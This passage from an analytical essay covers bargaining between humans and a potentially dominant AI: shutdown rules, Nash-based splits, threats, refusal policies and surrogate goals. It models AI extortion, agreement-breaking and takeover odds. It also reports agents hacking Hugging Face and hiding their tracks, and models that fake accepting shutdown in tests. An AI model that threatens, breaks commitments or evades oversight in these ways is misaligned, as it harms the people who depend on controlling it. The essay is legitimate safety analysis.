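Developers are also trying to build models that would accept human control even when they would gain by resisting. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi describes a new section that requires models to actively support oversight, correction and shutdown, keep their actions easy to follow, and flag any evidence that they are misaligned or that someone has compromised the oversight. They must not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step.

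Microsoft's draft has similar rules. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that models must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, and must not start pursuing goals of their own or keep working autonomously after their authorisation expires. The expiry rule is a small-scale return to human control, because the model has to stop if nobody does anything. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model should fail a task if it can't finish it without breaking the code.

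Rules like these set priorities before any bargaining starts. An AI that puts accepting shutdown ahead of everything else won't trade it for any quantity of paperclips. No weighted sum of ordinary utilities can represent this priority, because it violates the axiom that one thing can always outweigh a small enough probability of another.

If the training works, it solves the problem that made the other designs fail. An AI that would never fight gains no bargaining power from a 99% chance of winning, so humans can choose whatever fallback they like. This protection doesn't depend on humans being strong or useful, so it need not weaken as the AI improves.

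It is also the hardest protection to verify. If it is careful, a model that will accept shutdown only while it is weak behaves the same way in tests as one that will always accept it. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes Microsoft's planned evaluations, which begin with 15 basic behaviours that testers break down into traits they can score. In one scenario, a model should stop a file transfer when told to, without deciding on its own to undo the part it has finished. Such a test can catch a disobedient model, but we can't learn from it what an obedient one would do if it could take over.

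The companies don't claim much more than this. Microsoft has not yet trained any model on the draft. It calls the draft a "north star" and accepts that written objectives can't ensure alignment by themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms*. OpenAI says its current models don't fully reflect the new Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face and at times tried to cover their tracks, so publishing rules doesn't guarantee that models will follow them.

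An AI that negotiates over whether humans may correct it has already departed from the rule. Humans would therefore face hard negotiations mainly with AIs on which this protection had failed. Good training makes such a negotiation less likely, but it doesn't improve the terms if one takes place.

"Human control" in these documents also means control by particular humans. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users steer the model within what remains. Microsoft's draft gives priority to the code, then to the organisation that operates the model, then to the user. People outside these groups get whatever the rules give them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats benefiting humanity as a goal for the company, not for its models, so the interests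 of humanity at large depend on the rules the company chooses.

The company can also change those rules on its own. The principle that models should control and communicate side effects had the highest level of authority until the October revision, which lets users override it. Thezvi reports that this may make little practical difference. Still, the people the rule protects could not veto the change, and a guaranteed fallback should give them that power.

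### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

A strong party has little reason to accept any of these designs, so humans might do better to seek agreement while the outcome is still uncertain. Forethought models this with the United States and China. Each has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that it could take nearly all future resources. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both have logarithmic utility, so 10,000 units are worth 4, 100 units are worth 2 and 1 unit is worth 0.

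The gamble has an expected utility of 2, the same as 100 units for certain. An even split would give each country 5,000 units, so both would prefer it to the gamble. Either country would accept as little as 1% of the total.

The range of acceptable deals narrows as one side pulls ahead. A leader with probability p of winning will accept no less than 10^(4p) units, and the weaker side no less than 10^(4(1−p)). Both prefer an even split to the gamble as long as each has a chance of between about 8% and 92%. That doesn't mean they would agree on an even split, however. Adding Nash's rule to Forethought's numbers gives this:

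| Leader's chance | Least the leader would accept | Most the weaker side could get | Weaker side's share under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 99% | 50% |
| 80% | 16% | 84% | 22% |
| 90% | 40% | 60% | 12% |
| 95% | 63% | 37% | 6% |
| 99% | 91% | 9% | 1.5% |
| 99.9% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

A leader with a 90% chance of winning would rather have half than gamble, but Nash's rule gives it 88%. The weaker side is so afraid of ending up with a single unit that it settles for far less than the leader would be willing to concede.

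Forethought did not write its model for AIs, but we can apply it with an AI as the leader. An AI with a 99% chance of taking over and logarithmic utility would concede at most about 9% to humans, and Nash's rule would give them 1.5%. An AI that valued every unit equally would concede at most 1%. Even with only a 50% chance of taking over, it would refuse an equal split, because the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units to it and the split 5,000. The large gains in Forethought's model come from both sides' dislike of risk. Governments probably do dislike the risk of losing everything, but nobody knows whether a future AI would.

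Attitudes to risk also determine how far power can shift before a party breaks a signed agreement. A party with logarithmic utility that holds half the resources will keep the agreement until its chance of winning everything by breaking it passes 92%. A party that values every unit equally will break it at about 50%. So even with no enforcer, an even split could survive a large shift in power if the AI is cautious, but almost no shift if the AI values every unit equally.

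Forethought argues for making a deal soon because the two sides can expect their estimate of who will win to change, and on average such changes reduce the surplus from a deal. If both sides share the best available estimate, they can't predict which way it will move, because any predictable change would already be part of it. Suppose the odds are even now, and next year they will be 90 to 10 in favour of one side or the other. Under Nash's rule, each side can have 5,000 units today. If they wait, each has an even chance of getting about 8,850 or about 1,150, which it would value only as much as a certain 3,200 or so.

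The weaker side usually has more reason to hurry, while the leader may prefer to hold out. Forethought argues that the weaker side can persuade the leader to sign now by giving up a little more of the surplus, which is larger today.

The leader in this model is the side more likely to win eventually, which may not be the side with more power today. Humans can still switch off every existing AI, but if everyone expects AIs to be uncontrollable in ten years and expects humans to do nothing about it, the future AIs are already ahead. The period of even odds may be short, and it could pass while humans still appear to be in charge.

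Bargaining also comes closest to an impartial standard when the parties agree early. Harsanyi argued that people who did not know which position in society they would occupy would choose the arrangement with the highest weighted sum of everyone's utilities. In a shorter version of its argument, Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggests that deals made under shared ignorance tend to reflect mutual benefit and not bargaining power. That is true at even odds, where Nash's rule splits everything equally, but the ignorance has to be nearly complete. At odds of 80 to 20, neither side knows who will win, yet the weaker side gets only 22%.

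### The case against signing early

A reader of that shorter version objected that powerful parties have often broken their promises once they could, which is the commitment problem again. Even a cautious AI that signed at even odds would refuse anything below 91% once its odds reached 99%. Signing early improves the terms but doesn't enforce them, so the agreement still needs one of the designs above.

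Forethought's main worry is that people would make permanent decisions before they understood them. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and had never dealt in shares, and they sold their vouchers almost immediately to a small group of insiders for very little. People could also sell their claims to distant galaxies for very little, because those claims seem worthless to anyone who needs money now.

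It is also unclear who would sign such an agreement. No existing body can commit all of humanity, and a promise from today's model doesn't bind a successor with different goals. Governments can negotiate with each other over the distant future because each expects to still exist in some form when the agreement matters.

Forethought proposes several safeguards for early deals, but they are designed mostly for private individuals and work less well between humans and AIs. One is a cap on how much anybody may sign away, for example 10% of their eventual resources. If humans could never concede more than 10% of the total, they could not make a deal with a cautious AI whose chance of winning was above 75%, because it would demand more than 10%. The cap would therefore prevent a late settlement when humans most needed one, as well as a foolish early giveaway.

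Another safeguard is a clause that lets a trusted arbiter cancel a deal that was unwise when the parties made it. Suppose humans and a cautious AI sign an even split, there is a 20% chance that the arbiter will cancel it, and by then the AI's odds will have risen to 99%. To humans, the agreement is worth as much as getting about 930 units for certain, down from 5,000 without the clause. To the AI, it is worth about 5,600. The clause protects whichever side will be stronger when the arbiter rules, so humans should want it only if they worry more about having made an unwise deal than about the AI's later strength.

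The parties could also sign an agreement for a limited time. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members didn't know what Antarctica's resources would be worth to them, and that may have made agreement possible. Forethought suggests an agreement that covers only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years. But if power has shifted by the time the agreement expires, the new terms will reflect the shift. Under Nash's rule, humans who started with half the resources at even odds would get 6% if the AI's chance had risen to 95%. Both sides would know this from the start and might spend the 20 years racing for the stronger position.

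## Can threats be kept from setting the weights?

Humans could gain by arranging a better outcome for themselves if talks fail. An AI could gain by making that outcome worse for them, committing to do harm unless it gets better terms.

Suppose an AI and a group of humans can produce 100 units together, or 30 each if they don't reach a deal. Splitting the surplus equally gives each side 50. Now suppose the AI can credibly threaten an act that would leave it 1 unit worse off and humans 40 units worse off. If talks failed, the AI would have 29 units and humans would have −10, meaning they would lose 10 units of what they own outside the deal. Agreement is now worth 81 units more than failure, and each side gets half of that on top of what it would have if talks failed. The AI ends up with 69.5 units and humans with 30.5, so the AI gains 19.5 units without carrying out the threat.

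Under an equal split, a threat gains the threatener half the difference between what the target would lose if it were carried out and what the threatener would lose. If humans would lose more than 41 units from this act, the deal would leave them with less than the 30 they could have had with no deal and no threat.

Nash's 1953 model lets both sides do this. Each party first commits to a threat, and then each names a demand. If the demands are compatible, both parties get what they asked for, and if not, both carry out their threats. When the parties can pay each other in a common unit, each does best with the threat that maximises its own fallback minus the other's. Here is what happens if humans have an equally effective threat:

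| Who threatens | AI and humans without a deal | AI and humans with a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30, 30 | 50, 50 |
| Only the AI | 29, −10 | 69.5, 30.5 |
| Both | −11, −11 | 50, 50 |

Each side does better by threatening, whatever the other does. If both threaten, they again get 50 units each, but a breakdown wastes 122 units instead of 40. If one negotiation in ten breaks down for some unrelated reason, each side gets 48 units on average without threats and 43.9 with them.

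On a curved frontier, threats change the weights too. Suppose the ecologists in Tomasik's example could threaten, without harming themselves, to cut the welfarists' fallback from 20 to 0. Under Nash's rule, the welfarists' weight would fall from 0.40 to 0.34 and their utility from 33.3 to 25.8.

Whether threats can affect the weights depends on commitment. Once talks have failed, the AI would lose 1 unit and gain nothing by carrying out its threat, so humans should believe the threat only if something binds the AI to it. Nash assumed that something does. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, modelled the same situation with alternating offers and a risk of breakdown, both with and without commitment. Their results differed from those of the standard models, which they could recover only by adding assumptions. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation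 of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, gave Nash's solution a stronger justification. They also extended it to parties who deal with each other repeatedly under contracts, where enforcing threats is much less of a problem. An AI that expects to negotiate again may well carry out a threat at a loss to protect its reputation.

### Letting threats count

The coco value, short for "cooperative-competitive", is a well-known solution that openly rewards the ability to do harm. Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai introduced it in 2013. It applies to two parties who can pay each other, and it splits their situation into a cooperative game, where each party receives half of the total, and a competitive game, where each receives half of the difference between its own payoff and the other's. The coco value adds the best result from the cooperative game to the result of the competitive game when both parties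 play to win. In the example, the AI gets half of 100 from cooperation and half of 39 from competition, for a total of 69.5 again.

The blogger Diffractor objects in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that the coco value gives everyone a reason to keep inventing worse things to do to everyone else. If you invent a way to do somebody $1,000 of harm at no cost to yourself, the coco value entitles you to $500 for not using it.

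The Kalais showed that the coco value is the only solution that satisfies a short list of reasonable-looking axioms, so a solution that doesn't reward threats has to give up one of them. Diffractor gives up the axiom that having more options never hurts a party. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If your car has no steering wheel, through no fault of yours, a sensible opponent will swerve. If it has one, the opponent can demand that you swerve sometimes, so the extra option hurts you. Likewise, you might pay a lot to someone who couldn't otherwise avoid hurting you, but that is no reason to pay someone who could just as easily not hurt you.

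### Taking threats out of the fallback

The philosopher David Gauthier proposed a moral restriction on the fallback in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). No party may bargain from an advantage it gained by making others worse off than they would have been in its absence. This rules out the AI's threat, so the fallback returns to 30 each and the split to 50 each. In the earlier power station example, the restriction would also exclude what the AI could get by seizing the station, which lowers its share from 75 units to 55.

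To use Gauthier's baseline, we must be able to say what each party would have had without the other. Without humans, the AI would never have existed. If we set its fallback at 0 for that reason and leave the humans' at 30, an equal split of the surplus gives humans 65 units. If we instead set the AI's fallback at what it could produce by itself now that it exists, humans get 50.

It also assumes that a strong party has a reason to comply. Gauthier's reason was that deals made under coercion don't last. If masters free their slaves in return for a promise to keep serving, the former slaves have no reason to keep that promise once the masters have given up the means of coercion. But an AI that could still do 40 units of harm after signing wouldn't have this problem.

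Diffractor's own first suggestion relies less on moral judgments. The fallback should be what the parties would really do if talks failed, with each pursuing its own interests and not trying to influence the bargain. The AI would then have no reason to give up a unit to hurt humans, so its threat wouldn't count. Diffractor admits that there may be many such fallbacks and no principled way to choose among them. A reader pointed out that parties would also gain by changing their preferences before they bargain. If the AI built a successor that gained 1 unit from the harmful act instead of losing 1, the successor really would do it if talks failed, so the act would count as its fallback and the successor would get 70.5 units.

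Diffractor later developed the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value. In this calculation, one party is chosen at random to move first. It picks its action and compensates the other party just enough to do what maximises the total instead of what suits that other party best. The second party takes whatever else the two could gain together. Each party's ROSE value is its average payoff across the two orders.

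In the example, suppose each side keeps 50 units when the two work together, unless it gives some away. If the AI moves first and cooperates, the total is 100 and humans can get 50 by acting in their own interest, so the AI can extract 50. If it also does the 40 units of harm, the total falls to 59 and the most humans can get falls to 10, so the AI can extract only 49. The harm reduces what humans would settle for, but it reduces the total by at least as much. Humans can also extract 50 when they move first, so the ROSE value is 50 each.

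The protection weakens if the harm is conditional. Suppose the AI can arrange to do the harm only if humans give away less than 40 of their 50 units. Humans then get 10 whether or not they comply, and the total stays at 100 if they do, so the AI can extract 90. Averaging over the two orders gives it 70, slightly more than the coco value did. But ROSE caps the AI's value at 75, because humans can't give away more than their 50 units however severe the threat. Under the coco value, the AI's value rises without limit as the threat gets worse. Diffractor was unsure whether a better solution exists.

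Like Gauthier's baseline, ROSE is a rule that parties could choose to follow. It assumes that they can pay each other and that both accept the method. An AI that expected 69.5 units from making threats would need some reason to accept 50.

### Refusing to give in

Humans could, on their own, adopt a policy of never giving in to threats. An AI that believes they will follow it gains nothing by making a threat and loses a unit by carrying one out. Some governments refuse to pay ransoms for the same reason.

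Refusing leaves humans worse off than giving in if the AI makes the threat anyway. Let q be the chance that it does, perhaps because it committed itself before it learned of the policy or because it expects humans to give in. Humans who always refuse can expect 50(1 − q) − 10q units, and humans who always give in can expect 30.5. Refusing is better if q is below about a third. So a refusal policy has to be public and convincing before the AI decides what to commit to, and it works only against an AI that chooses its threats by whether it expects to gain from them.

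Flat refusal is also a bad answer to an honest disagreement. Suppose the AI makes no threat but sincerely thinks it deserves 60 units, while humans think 50 is fair. If humans refuse outright, both sides get 30. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested refusing only some of the time. If humans accept the 60–40 split with a probability just under two thirds, the AI gets just under 50 units on average, so it gains nothing by asking for more than humans consider fair. Humans get about 37 on average, which is more than the 30 they would get by always refusing.

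### Telling a threat from a refusal to trade

Any policy against threats needs a definition of one, and the obvious definitions disagree. Forethought observes that when two parties trade, both can agree that the arrangement made nothing worse, whereas the target of a threat would usually prefer that the other party had never been around, whether or not it gives in. This is close to Gauthier's test. Diffractor's test is whether a party would still do the thing if it had no hope of influencing the talks. Here are four things an AI might do without a deal:

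| What the AI does | Are humans worse off than if it didn't exist? | Would it do this anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a new drug to itself to save electricity | No | Yes |
| Releases a pathogen for which it has no other use | Yes | No |
| Takes farmland for its power plants | Yes | Yes |
| Turns down 60 units to hold out for 70, though it has only 30 alone | No | No |

Under both tests, keeping the drug is an ordinary refusal to trade and releasing the pathogen is a threat. Gauthier's test also rules out taking the farmland, but Diffractor's allows it, because the AI really wants the land. So a rule based on Diffractor's test would protect humans from extortion but not from conquest. Diffractor's test also rules out hard bargaining over a price, which most people consider legitimate.

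Dependence makes it even harder to distinguish a threat from a refusal to work. An AI that stops running hospitals is only declining to work. But if the hospitals let their human staff go years ago, patients will die who would have lived if the AI had never existed.

Humans should also be careful about which threats they rule out, because much of their leverage comes from the damage a war would do, some of which they would inflict by choice. Fighting back when attacked passes Diffractor's test, since people would do it anyway, but promising to wreck the data centres if talks fail does not pass if people need those data centres too. An AI trained never to give in to threats might also treat "accept oversight or we will switch you off" as a threat.

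Two parties that both refuse to give in can destroy each other. In the game of Chicken, two drivers who have decided to go straight can each regard the other's refusal to swerve as a threat.

### Demands that don't fit together

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes how this could happen between AIs. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both might lock in the demand before either sees that the other has done the same.

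Both AIs can lock in 60 units without either being foolish. With the payoffs used above, an AI that locks in 60 gets 60 if the other settles for 40, and 30 if the other has also locked in 60. Locking in is better than settling for 40 if the chance that the other will settle is above a third. If both AIs put that chance at a half, both lock in 60 and both get 30.

In an equilibrium, each party's plan is the best reply to what the others do, so the two AIs could not both be wrong about each other in this way. DiGiovanni's general model of AI bargaining, discussed earlier, drops the assumption that agents reach an equilibrium. It also adds a period before the talks in which each AI decides what to commit to, when to commit, and how much to find out about the other first. The commitments can be conditional. For example, an AI might demand everything if it can prove that the other will give in,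 and otherwise insist on at least half.

An AI may want to adopt a sophisticated bargaining procedure before it can prove to others that it will follow it. During this period, a rival may rush to commit to a high demand in the hope of influencing the AI. The AI can remove that incentive by closing the channel through which it would learn of the rival's commitment. The danger is that the rival may do the same, and then neither knows what the other has committed to.

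An AI could promise to withdraw its demand if it clashes with the other AI's. But a rival that knows this can make a high demand and wait for the withdrawal, so each AI has a reason not to make that promise. DiGiovanni's model covers only two agents at a time and leaves out reputation, which might restrain them. It also assumes that every commitment is fully credible, but real AIs might misjudge whether a commitment is a bluff.

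### Making failed threats harmless

If some talks will inevitably fail, the parties can at least make failure less destructive. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a way to do this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it a "surrogate goal" in a blog post the next year. A party gives its delegate an extra goal that nobody otherwise cares about, such as preventing a platinum sphere of a particular size from existing. Anyone who wants to threaten the party can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening something the party values.

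Suppose humans bargain through a delegate that minds the sphere as much as it minds the 40 units of harm, and making the sphere is slightly less bad for the AI than doing the harm. The AI will then prefer to threaten the sphere. The delegate gives in as readily as before, so humans still get about 30.5 units if the talks succeed. If the talks fail, the AI makes a sphere and humans keep their 30 units instead of falling to −10. With a 10% chance of failure, humans get 30.5 units on average instead of 26.5, and the AI loses nothing.

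A surrogate goal therefore protects humans if the threat is carried out, but the threat can still change the split. This is deliberate, because if the delegate resisted threats to the sphere more firmly than threats to what humans actually value, the AI would go back to threatening what they value.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) generalised the idea. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how parties bargain that is certain to leave each of them at least as well off, however they would have bargained without it. In the paper's example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to a representative. If both representatives send an army, the result is a devastating war. The countries can instead tell their representatives to send only a political leader to claim the desert, and to treat a clash between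 two leaders as if it were as bad as war. Each country's instruction applies only if the other gives the same one. Whichever country would have got the desert still gets it, but a harmless stand-off replaces any war.

This assumes that the representatives never choose an option that is worse for them whatever the other does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. It doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely a war was. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), by the same two researchers, applies similar reasoning to an outsider, such as a regulator, who can choose which game others will play.

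The parties could also simulate the war and honour the result. In the earlier example where humans had a 1% chance of winning, a simulated war would raise their expected payoff from fighting from 0.8% of the total to 1%. But the prospect of a real war got them a deal worth 10.8%, and the AI would have much less reason to offer that deal if it expected only a simulated war. Humans should therefore agree to a simulation only if the AI keeps bargaining as though the war would be real.

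DiGiovanni's agenda treats this as a central open problem. A party that knows failure will do little harm may raise its demands, much as people with insurance may take more risks, and others will refuse to take part if they expect that. One possible condition is that a party's demands must not depend on whether the other side takes part. A stricter condition is that they must match what the party would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part. An AI that demands 60% from everybody, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known the other side would refuse, meets the first condition but fails the stricter one.

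There may also be several safe improvements, each better for a different party, so the parties could fight over which to adopt. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial answer for AIs that can read each other's code. For example, two assistants must agree on a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second slot is the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant expects the other to yield to a program that never budges, both will refuse to budge and there will be no meeting. They could instead keep their demands but each attach a list of outcomes it would accept if the demands clash. If the lists overlap, they choose something from the overlap, such as the third slot.

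Under certain assumptions about what the parties believe, each prefers a program that guarantees it at least the worst payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. The main assumption is that nobody expects to be punished for being willing to renegotiate. The result doesn't require the parties to reach an equilibrium, but the guarantee is low. When two sides divide 100 units, one efficient outcome gives humans nothing. The guarantee would therefore raise humans only from −10 to 0 after a failed negotiation, while the AI would keep at least its 29.

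That could still matter enormously. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share of those values, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but they then compete to take over without using the device. Renegotiation gives the weaker agent no better claim on the successor's values, but it keeps the device from destroying the world.

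Developers could rule out such arrangements by accident. A precautionary rule against changing its values without human approval would prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal when it couldn't reach a human. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for that case. The exception would have to be very narrow, because an AI that wanted to escape control could claim that any new goal was a surrogate.

### The cost of a few executed threats

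In Forethought's essay on compromise, Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill argue that even rare failures to prevent threats could destroy much of the value of the future. A threatener picks whatever the target hates most, and terrible things may take fewer resources to make than good things of equal importance. Suppose a unit of resources spent carrying out threats does 50 times as much harm as a well-spent unit does good. If 1% of all resources goes to executed threats, about half the value of the future is lost. At 2%, the harm slightly outweighs all the good.

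The factor of 50 is only an illustration, and the conclusion depends on how one weighs good against bad. If the two count equally, threats have to consume a large part of all resources before they destroy most of the value. The argument is strongest on views that give suffering extra weight, or that set a limit on how good the future can be but none on how bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill are unsure which view is right, and conclude that preventing such threats is worth a lot of effort even if it requires giving up other things of value. They also say they have not studied the problem closely. Little public work on it exists, partly because researchers worry that publicising threats will encourage them.

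Threats can also do damage when nobody carries them out, because people with good values may be less willing to make them. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Bob, who cares a great deal about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob hands over resources for purposes he considers worthless. The more Bob cares, the more she can demand. In the example that opened this section, if the AI threatened an action that would set it back 1 unit and humans 100, the resulting bargain would leave humans with half a unit out of 100. A surrogate goal would spare the animals if the talks failed, but Bob would still lose the resources if the talks succeeded.

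A law against threats might help, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that every party would accept one or that it would last. The parties best placed to make threats would lose the most from such a law, and they would have to help enforce it.
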